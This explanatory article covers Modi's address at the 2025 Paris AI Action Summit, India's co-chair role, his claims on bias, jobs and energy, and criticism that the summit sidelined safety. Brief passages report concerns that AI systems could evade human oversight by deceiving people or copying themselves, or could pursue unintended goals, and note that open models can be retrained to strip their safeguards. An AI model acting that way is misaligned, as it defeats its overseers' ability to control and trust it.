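# Narendra Modi's co-chair address at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

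## What was the Paris summit, and why did India co-chair it?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in a series that Britain began in 2023. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted it and co-chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Modi gave the opening address on the second day, when heads of state and government met. He asked for common rules and standards for AI and for wider access to it in the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. He spoke again, much more briefly, at the end of the session and offered to host the next summit. Neither earlier summit had a chair from the Global South.

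### From "safety" to "action"

The first summit, the AI Safety Summit, met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse for weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control of the systems. The British government capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The meeting focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Twenty-eight states, including India and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that such models could cause grave harm. The summit also started a shared scientific assessment of the risks, the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit.

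The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, kept to the same subject. Only 11 signatories, including the EU, backed its leaders' declaration. The more practical result was that leading AI companies made voluntary commitments on how they would handle the dangers of their frontier models.

France dropped the word "safety" from the title and widened the agenda. It explained its plan to the other EU governments in a note of 26 November 2024, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). The note listed five topics: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was included under trust, but none of the three main results France hoped for concerned it directly. They were a platform to help countries build AI capacity, commitments to make AI less damaging to the environment, and a clearer and more inclusive system of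 global governance.

Many safety researchers were dismayed, but the organisers did not see the change of name as abandoning the earlier work. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* described safety and security as central to trust, and promised to take stock of the voluntary commitments that companies had already made. In CSIS's reading of the new name, "action" meant adoption of AI, and Macron wanted a message of optimism and opportunity. The guest list of more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries fits that reading. France also used the summit to announce more than €109 billion of promised investment in French AI.

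### How India came to the chair

France announced India as co-chair less than four weeks before the summit. The French note of November 2024 lists only France as host. On 12 December, officials of the French presidency told reporters that India was one of 90 countries invited and that France was "working very closely" with it on the preparations, according to the news agency report in Lokmat Times' *India very important country; invited for AI Action Summit* (2024). In early January, Macron told a gathering of French ambassadors that Modi would attend, as The Free Press Journal's *France To Host AI Summit On Feb 11-12* (2025) reported. On 15 January, a French minister, Clara Chappaz, announced after a cabinet meeting that the summit "will be co-chaired with India", according to an Agence France-Presse report, Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025).

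An Indian official co-chaired a preparatory group that met for seven months, so Modi's title of co-chair probably reflected India's existing involvement. The prime minister's own website, narendramodi.in, records him thanking Macron for the invitation to co-chair.

According to the press kit, India's role as co-chair included a seat on the steering committee, which gave general direction to the preparations, and on all five working groups, one for each topic. India also co-chaired the group on international governance. France handled the rest, with a French special envoy, Anne Bouverot, running the preparations alongside five thematic envoys and a secretariat in Paris. The five topics were in place before anyone publicly called India a co-chair. On the day itself, the role mostly gave India visibility. According to the Embassy of India, Paris (2025), Macron invited Modi to deliver the opening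 address "as the co-chair of the summit".

The French ambassador in New Delhi, Thierry Mathou, gave the fullest French explanation for choosing India in *India-France will harness AI's potential for global good* (2025), published in The Times of India on the day of the leaders' session. He cited a strategic partnership dating from 1998, a joint roadmap on cybersecurity and digital technology from 2019, and a common view of how governments should handle AI. An ambassador writing in his host country's press on such a day will naturally give warm reasons. There is a plainer one in the press kit, which includes a complaint that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. The summit was advertised as inclusive, so a co-chair from outside the usual circle was obviously useful.

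The arrangement was also familiar. France and India already shared the presidency of two international bodies, the International Solar Alliance and the Coalition for Disaster Resilient Infrastructure, according to their joint statement of 12 February (Embassy of India, Paris, 2025).

The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, said India's position in Paris showed that countries of the Global South were "not just participants but architects of the emerging AI order". That seems generous, since France had designed much of the summit by November. India formally shared the lead on only one part of the preparations, governance.

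### The working group on governance

Abhishek Singh, of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, led that group. Singh also ran the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's programme to fund AI in India. The group had 52 members: 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations (the press kit gives a looser count of 70 partners). Its task was to map what AI governance needs to cover and identify where existing efforts overlap or leave gaps.

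*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, summarised the group's results. The group used "governance" broadly to include regulation, codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, open standards and the sharing of good practice. Members found that established principles already covered much of the subject: inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, "robustness, security and safety", and accountability. They added topics that those principles serve less well, such as linguistic and cultural diversity, the structure of the AI market and democratic access to AI resources. They also wanted governments to anticipate social effects, such as those on work.

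The conclusion closest to India's concerns was about "enablers for progress". According to the statement, public infrastructure, open standards and the spread of skills matter as much to good governance as texts and commitments do. On this view, a government that gives its researchers access to chips and data is doing AI governance just as much as one that passes a law. This is very different from the Bletchley idea of AI governance, and quite close to what Modi would argue in his address.

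The group made less progress on harder questions. The co-chairs called its talks on making different countries' standards and policies work together "inconclusive". Singh and Verdier believed that the range of issues called for a designed system of AI governance, but conceded that the group had not properly debated the point. The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on self-reports from the bodies behind them. The rapporteurs chose not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those reports. It went instead to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement of September 2024 on digital cooperation. After seven months, the group had a map and some shared vocabulary, but no proposal that leaders could adopt.

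### What India brought with it

India had been building a record in AI governance for some years. In 2023 it held the presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. In their New Delhi declaration that September, the G20 leaders favoured an approach to AI that encouraged innovation while taking account of risks.

India was also a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and chaired it in 2024. Canada and France proposed GPAI in 2018, and it began work in June 2020 with 15 members. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies, hosts it. GPAI brings governments together with experts from universities, companies and civil society for research and practical projects on responsible AI, but it has no power to regulate. Its members met in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened, to agree a plan for the year.

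India's most distinctive asset was its digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems that a state builds or backs for everyone to use. The best-known examples are Aadhaar, a digital identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and the Unified Payments Interface, which lets customers of different banks pay each other instantly by phone. The state provides the shared system, and banks and private companies build services on it. Indian officials present this as evidence that a country with modest incomes can bring technology to more than a billion people without leaving the underlying systems to a few private firms. The joint statement also welcomed wider use of the payments system in France. It is less clear whether the model would work for AI, because adding a user to a payment system takes few extra resources, whereas training and running large AI models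 takes a great deal of compute (chips and data centres).

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Mathou describes it as covering access to computing, better data, the development of AI capabilities, talent, risk capital for start-ups, socially useful projects and ethical AI. India was thus asking for international help with access to AI while spending public money on the same problem at home.

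The last credential dated from 30 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit, when India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the country would have its own AI safety institute. Britain had created the first such body around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models and study their risks.

That announcement came amid the uproar over DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January. R1 came close to the best American models of the time at what appeared to be a much lower cost. IndBiz's *PM Modi chairs global AI governance at Paris Summit* (2025), a page on an Indian government website, described DeepSeek as having "disrupted the US-led AI industry". This was awkward for India because people would ask why no Indian firm had done as much without Silicon Valley's budgets, and because a Chinese product raised worries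 about where Indian users' data would go. India already wanted models and compute of its own, as the IndiaAI Mission was ten months old by then, but DeepSeek made the matter more urgent.

The Indian government did not want to take that quarrel to Paris. When a reporter asked at a press briefing on 7 February whether India would raise its reservations about DeepSeek at the summit, the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, replied that India "would like to pursue a positive agenda" (Ministry of External Affairs, *Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary on Prime Minister's overseas visit*, 2025). He listed India's priorities as responsible, trustworthy and ethical AI, fair access to the technology, data protection, and keeping AI from deepening the digital divide.

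### The Paris statement

Much of that list also appears in the text the summit produced, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Paris statement, as it is convenient to call it, names six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
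- conditions in which innovation can thrive, without concentration of the market;
- good effects on work and labour markets;
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet;
- more international cooperation on governance.

The statement is non-binding, sets no deadlines and applies only to civil uses of AI. It contains few concrete steps. Nine countries, including India, France, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to support shared data, open tools and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which the Global Digital Compact had already promised. On safety, the statement commends the Bletchley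 and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but adds no commitments on frontier AI.

Press and think-tank reports disagree about how many signed the summit's declaration. The official list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), dated 11 February, has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English version from the AI Action Summit (2025) on the Canadian prime minister's website has the same 60. CSIS gives 61. Another copy of the text has 73 entries because it adds bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, which would account for the figure of 57 states in some reports.

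India and China signed the summit's statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, for largely different reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The American government reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

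Modi's speeches probably had little effect on the wording of the summit statement. On 7 February, four days before the leaders met, the Council of the European Union (2025) sent EU governments a text "to be adopted". The final version mentions several later meetings, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but not a summit in India.

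## What did Modi say, and do his claims hold up?

Modi's opening address is just under 800 words long in the official English text on PMIndia, the website of the Prime Minister's Office. His closing remarks are about 100 words. The longest passage of the opening address, about a quarter of it, describes India's achievements. The rest covers bias, governance, access, jobs and energy, seldom with more than a few sentences on each.

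### The left-hand example

Modi began with what he called a simple experiment. He said that an AI app can explain an uploaded medical report in plain language, but that if you ask the same app to draw someone writing with their left hand, it will "most likely" draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed writers dominate its training data. He concluded that AI has amazing potential but also "many biases that we need to think carefully about".

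Journalists tested Modi's left-handed writing example the next day. PetaPixel's *Indian Prime Minister Says AI Can’t Generate Images of Left-Handed People Writing* reported tests of three image generators. DALL-E, which then made the pictures in OpenAI's ChatGPT, drew a right-handed writer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a right hand sketching, seen from an odd angle above. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew four pictures of right-handed people. In *PM Modi pointed out an AI flaw*, for Business Today, D'Cruze (2025) got the same result from ChatGPT, which drew a right-handed writer even when asked for someone writing with both hands. A week later, in *Why AI Can’t Show A Left-Handed Person, But Can Fake History*, Rizwan (2025) tested ChatGPT and Meta AI for the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, and neither could draw a left-handed writer.

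Modi was right about at least four products of February 2025. The tests were small, and none of the journalists reported how often each generator failed over many attempts. PetaPixel's headline changed his "most likely" to "can't", and its transcript has him warning of "vices" where the official text has "biases". All three journalists tested only the drawing. D'Cruze accepted explaining a medical report as standard for an AI app, although a wrong explanation would do far more harm than a drawing that shows the wrong hand.

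Modi's explanation is incomplete. Left-handed writers are rare in the training data, which explains why a generator draws a right-handed one when the request doesn't specify a hand. But rarity doesn't fully explain why a generator would fail to follow a plain instruction, since generators draw plenty of rare things on request. Himanshu Pandey, a digital anthropologist whom Rizwan interviewed, explained the rest. Generators learn from images paired with descriptions, and the descriptions often leave out which hand a person is using. The training data therefore contains few left-handed writers, and probably fewer still who are labeled as left-handed.

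Ignoring an explicit request for a left-handed writer is a different fault from defaulting to the right hand when nobody specified one. The journalists tested explicit requests. Modi's point about bias fits the default better, because a default can misrepresent people without anyone noticing. Jaspreet Bindra, an AI consultant quoted by D'Cruze, gave the example of generators that draw a man when asked for a doctor.

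Image generators have become better at following explicit requests since the speech. OpenAI replaced DALL-E in ChatGPT with GPT-4o's image generation, which reached paying customers on 25 March 2025, according to Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. A New York University web page, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), describes a test of the new version that July. The tester gave ChatGPT three chances at each picture and pointed out its mistakes between attempts. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the requests in November 2024. By July 2025 it was "very substantially improved", though still imperfect.

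The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns clocks. Advertisers usually photograph watches set to ten past ten, and image generators tend to reproduce that time. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that 47% of 100 clocks drawn by Google's Gemini Nano Banana showed 10:10, although the requested times varied. For another generator, Flux.2, the figure was 48% of 1,000. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) reports that written instructions reduce this bias only slightly, while attaching a drawing of the correct dial overcomes it. A current generator will probably draw a left-handed writer on request much more often than DALL-E did, but the clock results are a reason not to assume that it always will.

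The default to the right hand persists in at least one recent generator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied it with an automated method in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). An AI agent proposed a pattern, such as a stronger right-hand bias in some activities than in others. It then requested batches of 20 images without mentioning handedness, had the hand in each image classified, and ran a statistical test. A separate agent tried to reproduce each finding with 100 new requests. The method found about 13 patterns per run on average, and nearly all were reproduced.

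In one confirmed pattern, the generator drew right-handers more often in sports, such as pitching a baseball, than in everyday tasks such as writing notes or peeling fruit, so the bias was weaker in the kind of activity Modi had chosen. Only about one person in ten is left-handed, so a majority of right-handers isn't in itself a bias. The researchers therefore suggested that their agent test whether left-handers appeared in fewer than 10% of images.

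The same study gives a reason not to trust a handful of pictures. Madras and colleagues also tried methods in which AI agents reported patterns on their own judgement, without a statistical test. They estimated that 71% to 100% of the resulting claims about handedness were false, depending on the method.

### Governance and access

After discussing bias, Modi argued that common rules are needed because AI is developing at unprecedented scale and speed, people are adopting it even faster, and countries depend on one another. He called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that reflect shared values, address risks and build trust. He proposed no treaty, regulator or means of enforcement, and did not say who should write the standards or what they should require.

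Modi's argument from interdependence is a sound reason for governments to coordinate. A company can train a model in one country, on chips made in another, for users in a third, so any one government's rules cover only part of the chain. But the argument doesn't establish what the common rules should be, and two governments that disagreed completely about how strictly to regulate AI could both have endorsed it.

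His definition of governance had more substance. It included managing "risks and rivalries", promoting innovation and using it for the global good, and "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". Access is the unusual item, since many people would treat a shortage of chips in poor countries as a matter of development aid or industrial policy. If access is part of governance, a rich country can fail at governance by leaving others without compute as well as by not controlling its own companies. The working group that India co-chaired had reached much the same view.

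The parts of such a broad definition can conflict. Holding back a model that could help someone build a weapon reduces risk but also limits access. Modi did not say whether reducing risk or widening access should come first. He asked leaders only to "think deeply and discuss openly" about innovation and governance.

On access, he said the Global South lacks compute, talent, data and money. His remedy was to "pool together resources and talent", but he did not suggest a fund, contributions or a rule for deciding who would receive what.

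### Open-source systems and unbiased data

The line about pooling resources was the first of six consecutive sentences in which Modi said "we must", without specifying who "we" were. He said the aim was to improve health, education and agriculture, and to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, UN members' targets for 2030. Besides pooling resources, he called for open-source systems, better data, technology that more people could use and shape, action on cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes, and technology rooted in "local ecosystems".

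Modi mentioned open source in one sentence: "We must develop open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency." Open-source AI means systems whose code, and often trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training), anyone may download, inspect and change. Modi did not ask any company to release an existing model or discuss whether some models might be too dangerous to release.

Open source has a fairly strong connection to access, since a developer in Nairobi or Pune can use a free model without paying a foreign provider and can adapt it to local languages, though running it still takes compute. The connection to trust is weaker. Anyone may inspect an open model's weights, but these are often billions of numbers, and reading them does not show how the model will behave.

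The request for "quality data sets, free from biases" is hard to satisfy, as Modi's own example of left-handed writing shows. If a tenth of the writers in a collection of pictures are left-handed, the collection matches the population but gives a generator relatively few examples of left-handed writing to learn from. Raising the share to half would probably help the generator follow instructions, but it would misrepresent how people write. Which collection is better depends on its use. Aarushi Gupta, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab, told Rizwan that biases differ between countries, cultures and languages, and that finding them takes social scientists as well as engineers. Finding these biases is a more workable aim than creating data without any, and it fits Modi's remark about local ecosystems.

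### Jobs

Modi called job losses AI's "most feared disruption" and answered the fear in three sentences. History has shown, he said, that technology does not make work vanish but transforms it, and brings kinds of employment that did not exist before. Countries should therefore invest in training people and retraining them. Laid out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Earlier technologies changed work and created new kinds of jobs, without making work as a whole disappear.
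2. AI will affect work in much the same way.
3. People can move into the new jobs if they get the right training.

Modi stated only the first. It is a reasonable claim about total employment over long periods, and many economists would accept it. It is less reassuring for individual workers, because total employment can recover while someone whose trade has vanished never earns as much again.

The second premise is the weak point. A few minutes earlier, Modi had called AI "very different from other technology milestones in human history", and the more AI differs from earlier technologies, the less their history proves about it. He could have replied that AI differs in speed and scale but not in its eventual effect on the demand for labour. But speed matters a great deal here, because retraining can take years. The third premise also depends on the new jobs being ones that AI will not soon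 be able to do too.

So far, the American evidence supports Modi on total employment but gives much less support to his optimism about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes this mainly to firms hiring fewer young people. The findings also complicate Modi's proposed remedy, training. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is what much formal training teaches, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge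 learned through practice. The economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when they account for education. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

Indian evidence points the same way, though less firmly. *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 651 respondents in India's IT industry between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that total employment was still growing but hiring had slowed, especially at entry level. The study, which OpenAI supported, is subtitled *This Time Is No Different*, an argument from history very like Modi's. Only 4% of firms had trained more than half their staff in AI skills, so the investment he called for had barely begun even in the industry that most obviously needed it. *India's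 Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used national labour surveys from 2018 to 2025 and found that even the occupations most exposed to AI had kept adding jobs, while moderately exposed ones stagnated. Much of that period came before generative AI was widely used. The Indian government's own Economic Survey of January 2026 was more pessimistic than Modi. According to Storyboard18's *AI infrastructure risks pose threat to India's IT job engine* (2026), it found a persistent shift in demand away from routine mental work, though no abrupt loss of jobs. NDTV's *Techie Jobs At Risk* quotes the survey's description of this shift as a "quiet drift" and its warning that India risked growth without jobs.

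### Energy and India's record

Modi accepted that AI uses a lot of power and said its future would require green electricity. He presented cooperation with France on AI as a natural next step after the two countries' work in the International Solar Alliance. He also wanted models to be efficient in size and in their use of data and other resources. This would suit a country short of compute, because smaller models are cheaper to train and run.

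Modi cited the human brain, which composes poetry and designs spaceships on "less power than most lightbulbs". The brain uses roughly 20 watts, well below an old 60-watt bulb but about twice what a common LED bulb needs. The comparison still supports his point that intelligence need not consume enormous amounts of electricity, although it doesn't show how to build a machine that efficient.

In the passage on India, Modi mixed solid achievements with boasts. He said the country had built digital public infrastructure for more than 1.4 billion people at very low cost. He mentioned the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a framework that lets people consent to share their records, such as bank data, with other institutions. He called this approach the foundation of India's AI mission, and recalled that the G20 had agreed under India's presidency to harness AI "Responsibly, for Good,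 and for All".

Some of the other claims are difficult to check. Modi said that India "leads in AI adoption" without giving a measure or a ranking. His claim that India has one of the world's largest pools of AI talent is plausible, since Mishra and colleagues put its software developers at nearly five million, the most of any country, though most software developers are not AI specialists. He said that India was building its own large language model, suited to its diversity, but did not name a developer or a completion date. The claim most relevant to the Global South was that India pools compute through a public-private partnership and offers it cheaply to start-ups and researchers. Other countries could copy this mechanism, and Modi said that India was ready to share its experience, but he did not offer them any of the compute.

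Modi ended on human responsibility. He said that some people worry machines will become more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to their "collective future and shared destiny". His only closing request was that this sense of responsibility guide the leaders.

### The closing remarks

When Modi spoke again at the end of the session, he said that the day had shown unity of vision and purpose. This somewhat overstated the agreement, since the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. In the published text, *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (2025), he then welcomed the decision to set up an "AI Foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI". He credited both to France and promised India's full support, but did not mention money or staff.

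Modi then asked for the Global Partnership on AI, which India had chaired the year before, to become "truly global in nature" and to include more of the Global South and its "priorities, concerns and needs". This was the only request in either speech to change an existing institution. It was more specific than anything in the opening address because it named an organisation and a fault in it. But he did not say how many countries should join, whether poorer members should pay less, or whether the body should stay with the OECD.

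Near the end of his closing address, just before his thanks, Modi said India "would be happy to host the next Summit". The official press release on PMIndia presents this offer as settled, saying he announced that India "will be hosting" the next summit. Because this appears in the same paragraph as a long summary of the opening address, a reader could easily conclude that he said it there, but the opening address does not mention a future summit. The release does link to the separate texts of both speeches.

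## How did the speech treat AI safety, and how was it received?

In his opening address, Modi named bias, cyber security, disinformation, deepfakes, job losses and heavy energy use as problems with AI. Near the end he also mentioned machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but only as a worry that some people have. He named no risks in his closing remarks.

Modi spent several sentences each on bias, jobs and energy, but only one on cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes together, saying that "we must address concerns" about them. This was the closest he came to AI safety as the Bletchley summit understood it, since the governments there also worried about cyberattacks and disinformation. He did not say whether his concern about cyber security was, for example, that an AI model could help criminals break into a power grid, or simply that a company might protect its customers'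 data badly.

The words "safety" and "safe" do not appear in PMIndia's official text of Modi's opening address or in that of his closing remarks, *Concluding Address by PM at the AI Action Summit, Paris*. PMIndia's official press release, *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, mentions "safe and trusted governance of AI", but as a theme of the summit rather than something Modi talked about.

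The missing word matters because he did not cover the subject in other terms either. He did not mention the use of AI to make weapons, the testing of models before release, or the promises that 16 companies had made in Seoul nine months earlier. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, those companies said they would not develop or deploy an AI system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

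None of this was new to the Indian government, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) covers deliberate misuse, loss of control, biotechnology and safety testing. In his long passage on India's achievements, Modi could have mentioned the AI safety institute the country had just announced. AI safety was also in the news. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, had presented the report in Paris five days before the speech, according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

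So the omission looks like a choice of emphasis. It is not good evidence that India had turned against safety work, especially since Modi proposed transparent "glass box" safety rules a year later, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

### The answer to the worry about superior machines

In one sentence, Modi answered the worry about machines surpassing humans by saying that only humans hold the key to humanity's future. This was true in February 2025, when people decided which AI systems to build, where to use them and when to switch them off. But the worry is about a later time, when machines might be more capable than the people in charge of them. The dispute is over whether humans would still control their future then, and Modi gave no reason to think they would.

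Modi could have argued that AI systems will never pursue aims of their own, or that governments would stop development before it became dangerous. He would have had to defend either argument against statements by governments and companies. The signatories at Bletchley accepted that nobody fully understood the capabilities of frontier models, which made the risks hard to predict. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. One of their examples was an AI system that evades human oversight by deceiving people or by copying itself and adapting, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote in its statement on the Paris summit that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals unless developers train them very carefully. None of this proves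 that humans will lose control of AI, but it does mean that people have to work to keep control.

The sentence can also be read more kindly. Modi went on to say, "That sense of responsibility must guide us," so he may have meant that humans are answerable for what becomes of AI and cannot blame the machines. This is sensible, but Modi ended his speech there. It would have made a good opening for a speech about safety, because people who are responsible for a powerful machine ought to test it.

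### Counting the word "safety"

His silence fits a trend in the summit declarations. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counted the references to "AI safety" in each one. They found 15 in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration and 6 in the Paris statement. (They found none in the declaration of the Delhi summit that followed.)

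The figures are right only if every "safe" is counted as well as every "safety". The Seoul figure is the loosest, because the main text of the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) has 12 such words, and reaching 14 requires also counting the title and the word "safeguards".

| Declaration | Carnegie India's count | "Safety" in the main text | "Safe" in the main text | Endorsed by |
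|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

Each of these counts drops in Paris. The Paris statement is at least as long as the Seoul one, so length doesn't explain the drop. Modi's opening address is about as long as both and would score zero.

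The AI Action Summit statement uses "safe" or "safety" six times, but none of these references comes with a promise of new work. "Safe" appears twice, both times in a string of adjectives with "secure and trustworthy". "Safety" appears once in a list of topics for global reflection, once in a general remark about trust, and twice in a sentence praising the earlier summits. At Bletchley, by contrast, the signatories set themselves an agenda of identifying frontier risks and building tools to test for them. In Seoul they supported the creation of safety institutes and cooperation between them.

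The leaders in Seoul "noted" the companies' voluntary safety commitments at the summit where the companies made them, and the Paris signatories used the same verb. An essay on the trade and development website eTrade for all pointed out the Paris wording, which in diplomatic language falls just short of ignoring the commitments. Because the verb was not new, it is weaker evidence of the decline than it looks.

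### Did the summit neglect serious risks?

The best-known criticism from safety researchers targeted the summit and its statement and did not single out Modi. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reported that Bengio wrote that the timescale of AI's major risks requires world leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". *'Devoid of any meaning'* quotes Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the statement's "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards for international cooperation. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who had seen a leaked draft, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

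Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called the summit a missed opportunity, and his company was more specific than most about what it wanted. Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the danger from cyberattacks, weapons and AI systems acting on their own, partly through outside evaluators. It expected AI to resemble a new country populated by highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

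Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended the summit, described how little room the organisers gave AI safety. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he wrote that experts presented their work on emerging threats at events they had hurriedly arranged in hotels around Paris, and that the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. He also recalled an "opening address" that dismissed existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as science fiction. Transformer attributes that remark to the French envoy, Anne Bouverot; it was not from Modi's address.

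Transformer slightly overstates its case when it also says that Paris ignored the promises made in Seoul "entirely", since the statement mentions them and Anthropic welcomed the safety plans companies had committed to before the summit. The governments' own unfinished work is better evidence for the critics. Ministers in Seoul had planned to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready for discussion before the French summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

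David Leslie, an ethics researcher at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with harms already happening. He also wanted more from the summit on access to compute and on fair terms between large technology companies and smaller countries, especially in the Global South. Modi had raised these themes himself, so even someone who shared his priorities could be disappointed by the results.

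### The case for a wider agenda

Defenders of the summit thought the earlier meetings had been too narrow. The essay on eTrade for all called Paris "a triumph of clarity and purpose" because it moved attention from speculative long-term risks to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration. Singh and colleagues argued from the perspective of poorer countries. Most of these countries will adopt AI systems built by others, and their pressing questions are who controls the chips and data, and whether useful applications reach the people who need them. Singh and colleagues thought these subjects should be central to international cooperation, without waiting for governments to deal with safety first.

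The Atlantic Council noted the criticism that countries of the Global South had only symbolic representation at the Bletchley summit, and saw the Paris guest list as an attempt to address that criticism.

US Vice President JD Vance raised a different suspicion, which eTrade for all quotes with approval. He said that when a huge established company asks for safety regulation, people should ask who would benefit from it. That is a fair question to put to Anthropic, which might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. It is a much weaker objection to Bengio or Russell, who are academics.

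The claim that the earlier agenda neglected development is only partly right, because the Bletchley signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, although they made no definite promises. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in the RUSI commentary that Bletchley was meant to complement work on sharing the benefits of AI at the United Nations, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI. Frontier risk had no comparable forum elsewhere, so widening the summits' agenda set back work on frontier risk more than Bletchley had set back work on development.

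The number of signatories also needs careful interpretation. The Paris statement had about twice as many as the Bletchley Declaration, partly because France invited many more countries. The wider agenda probably helped too, since a country with no frontier AI company has more reason to sign a text about access than one about testing frontier models. But the United States and Britain, home to most of the leading frontier companies, had signed at Bletchley and did not sign in Paris. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for the lowest common denominator often produces platitudes.

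Much of the disagreement is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Governments can reasonably spend a summit on access and jobs if those capabilities are decades away, but doing so is a harmful delay if they are a few years away, as Amodei believed. The audience in Paris mostly behaved as if there was time. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built in their own countries than in discussing safety.

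Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to address extreme risks in a separate, narrower process, limited to the most advanced models and built around technical and security experts. He thought it would be a mistake to push these risks back onto the agenda of the next summit, in India, because a meeting that also covered inclusion, growth and present harms would produce diluted results on all of them. His proposal conflicts with Modi's definition of governance, which combines risk, innovation and access. A narrow process would probably get more done on testing, but it would also leave most of the decisions to the few countries that have frontier AI companies, which was the Global South's original complaint.

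### Does open-source AI help or harm safety?

Modi's call for open-source systems that "enhance trust and transparency" touches on one of the sharper disputes in AI safety. Publishing a model's weights helps safety because researchers anywhere can test the model, look for hidden faults and fix them without asking permission. But anyone can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see who is using the model or for what purpose, and cannot recall the copies if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability.

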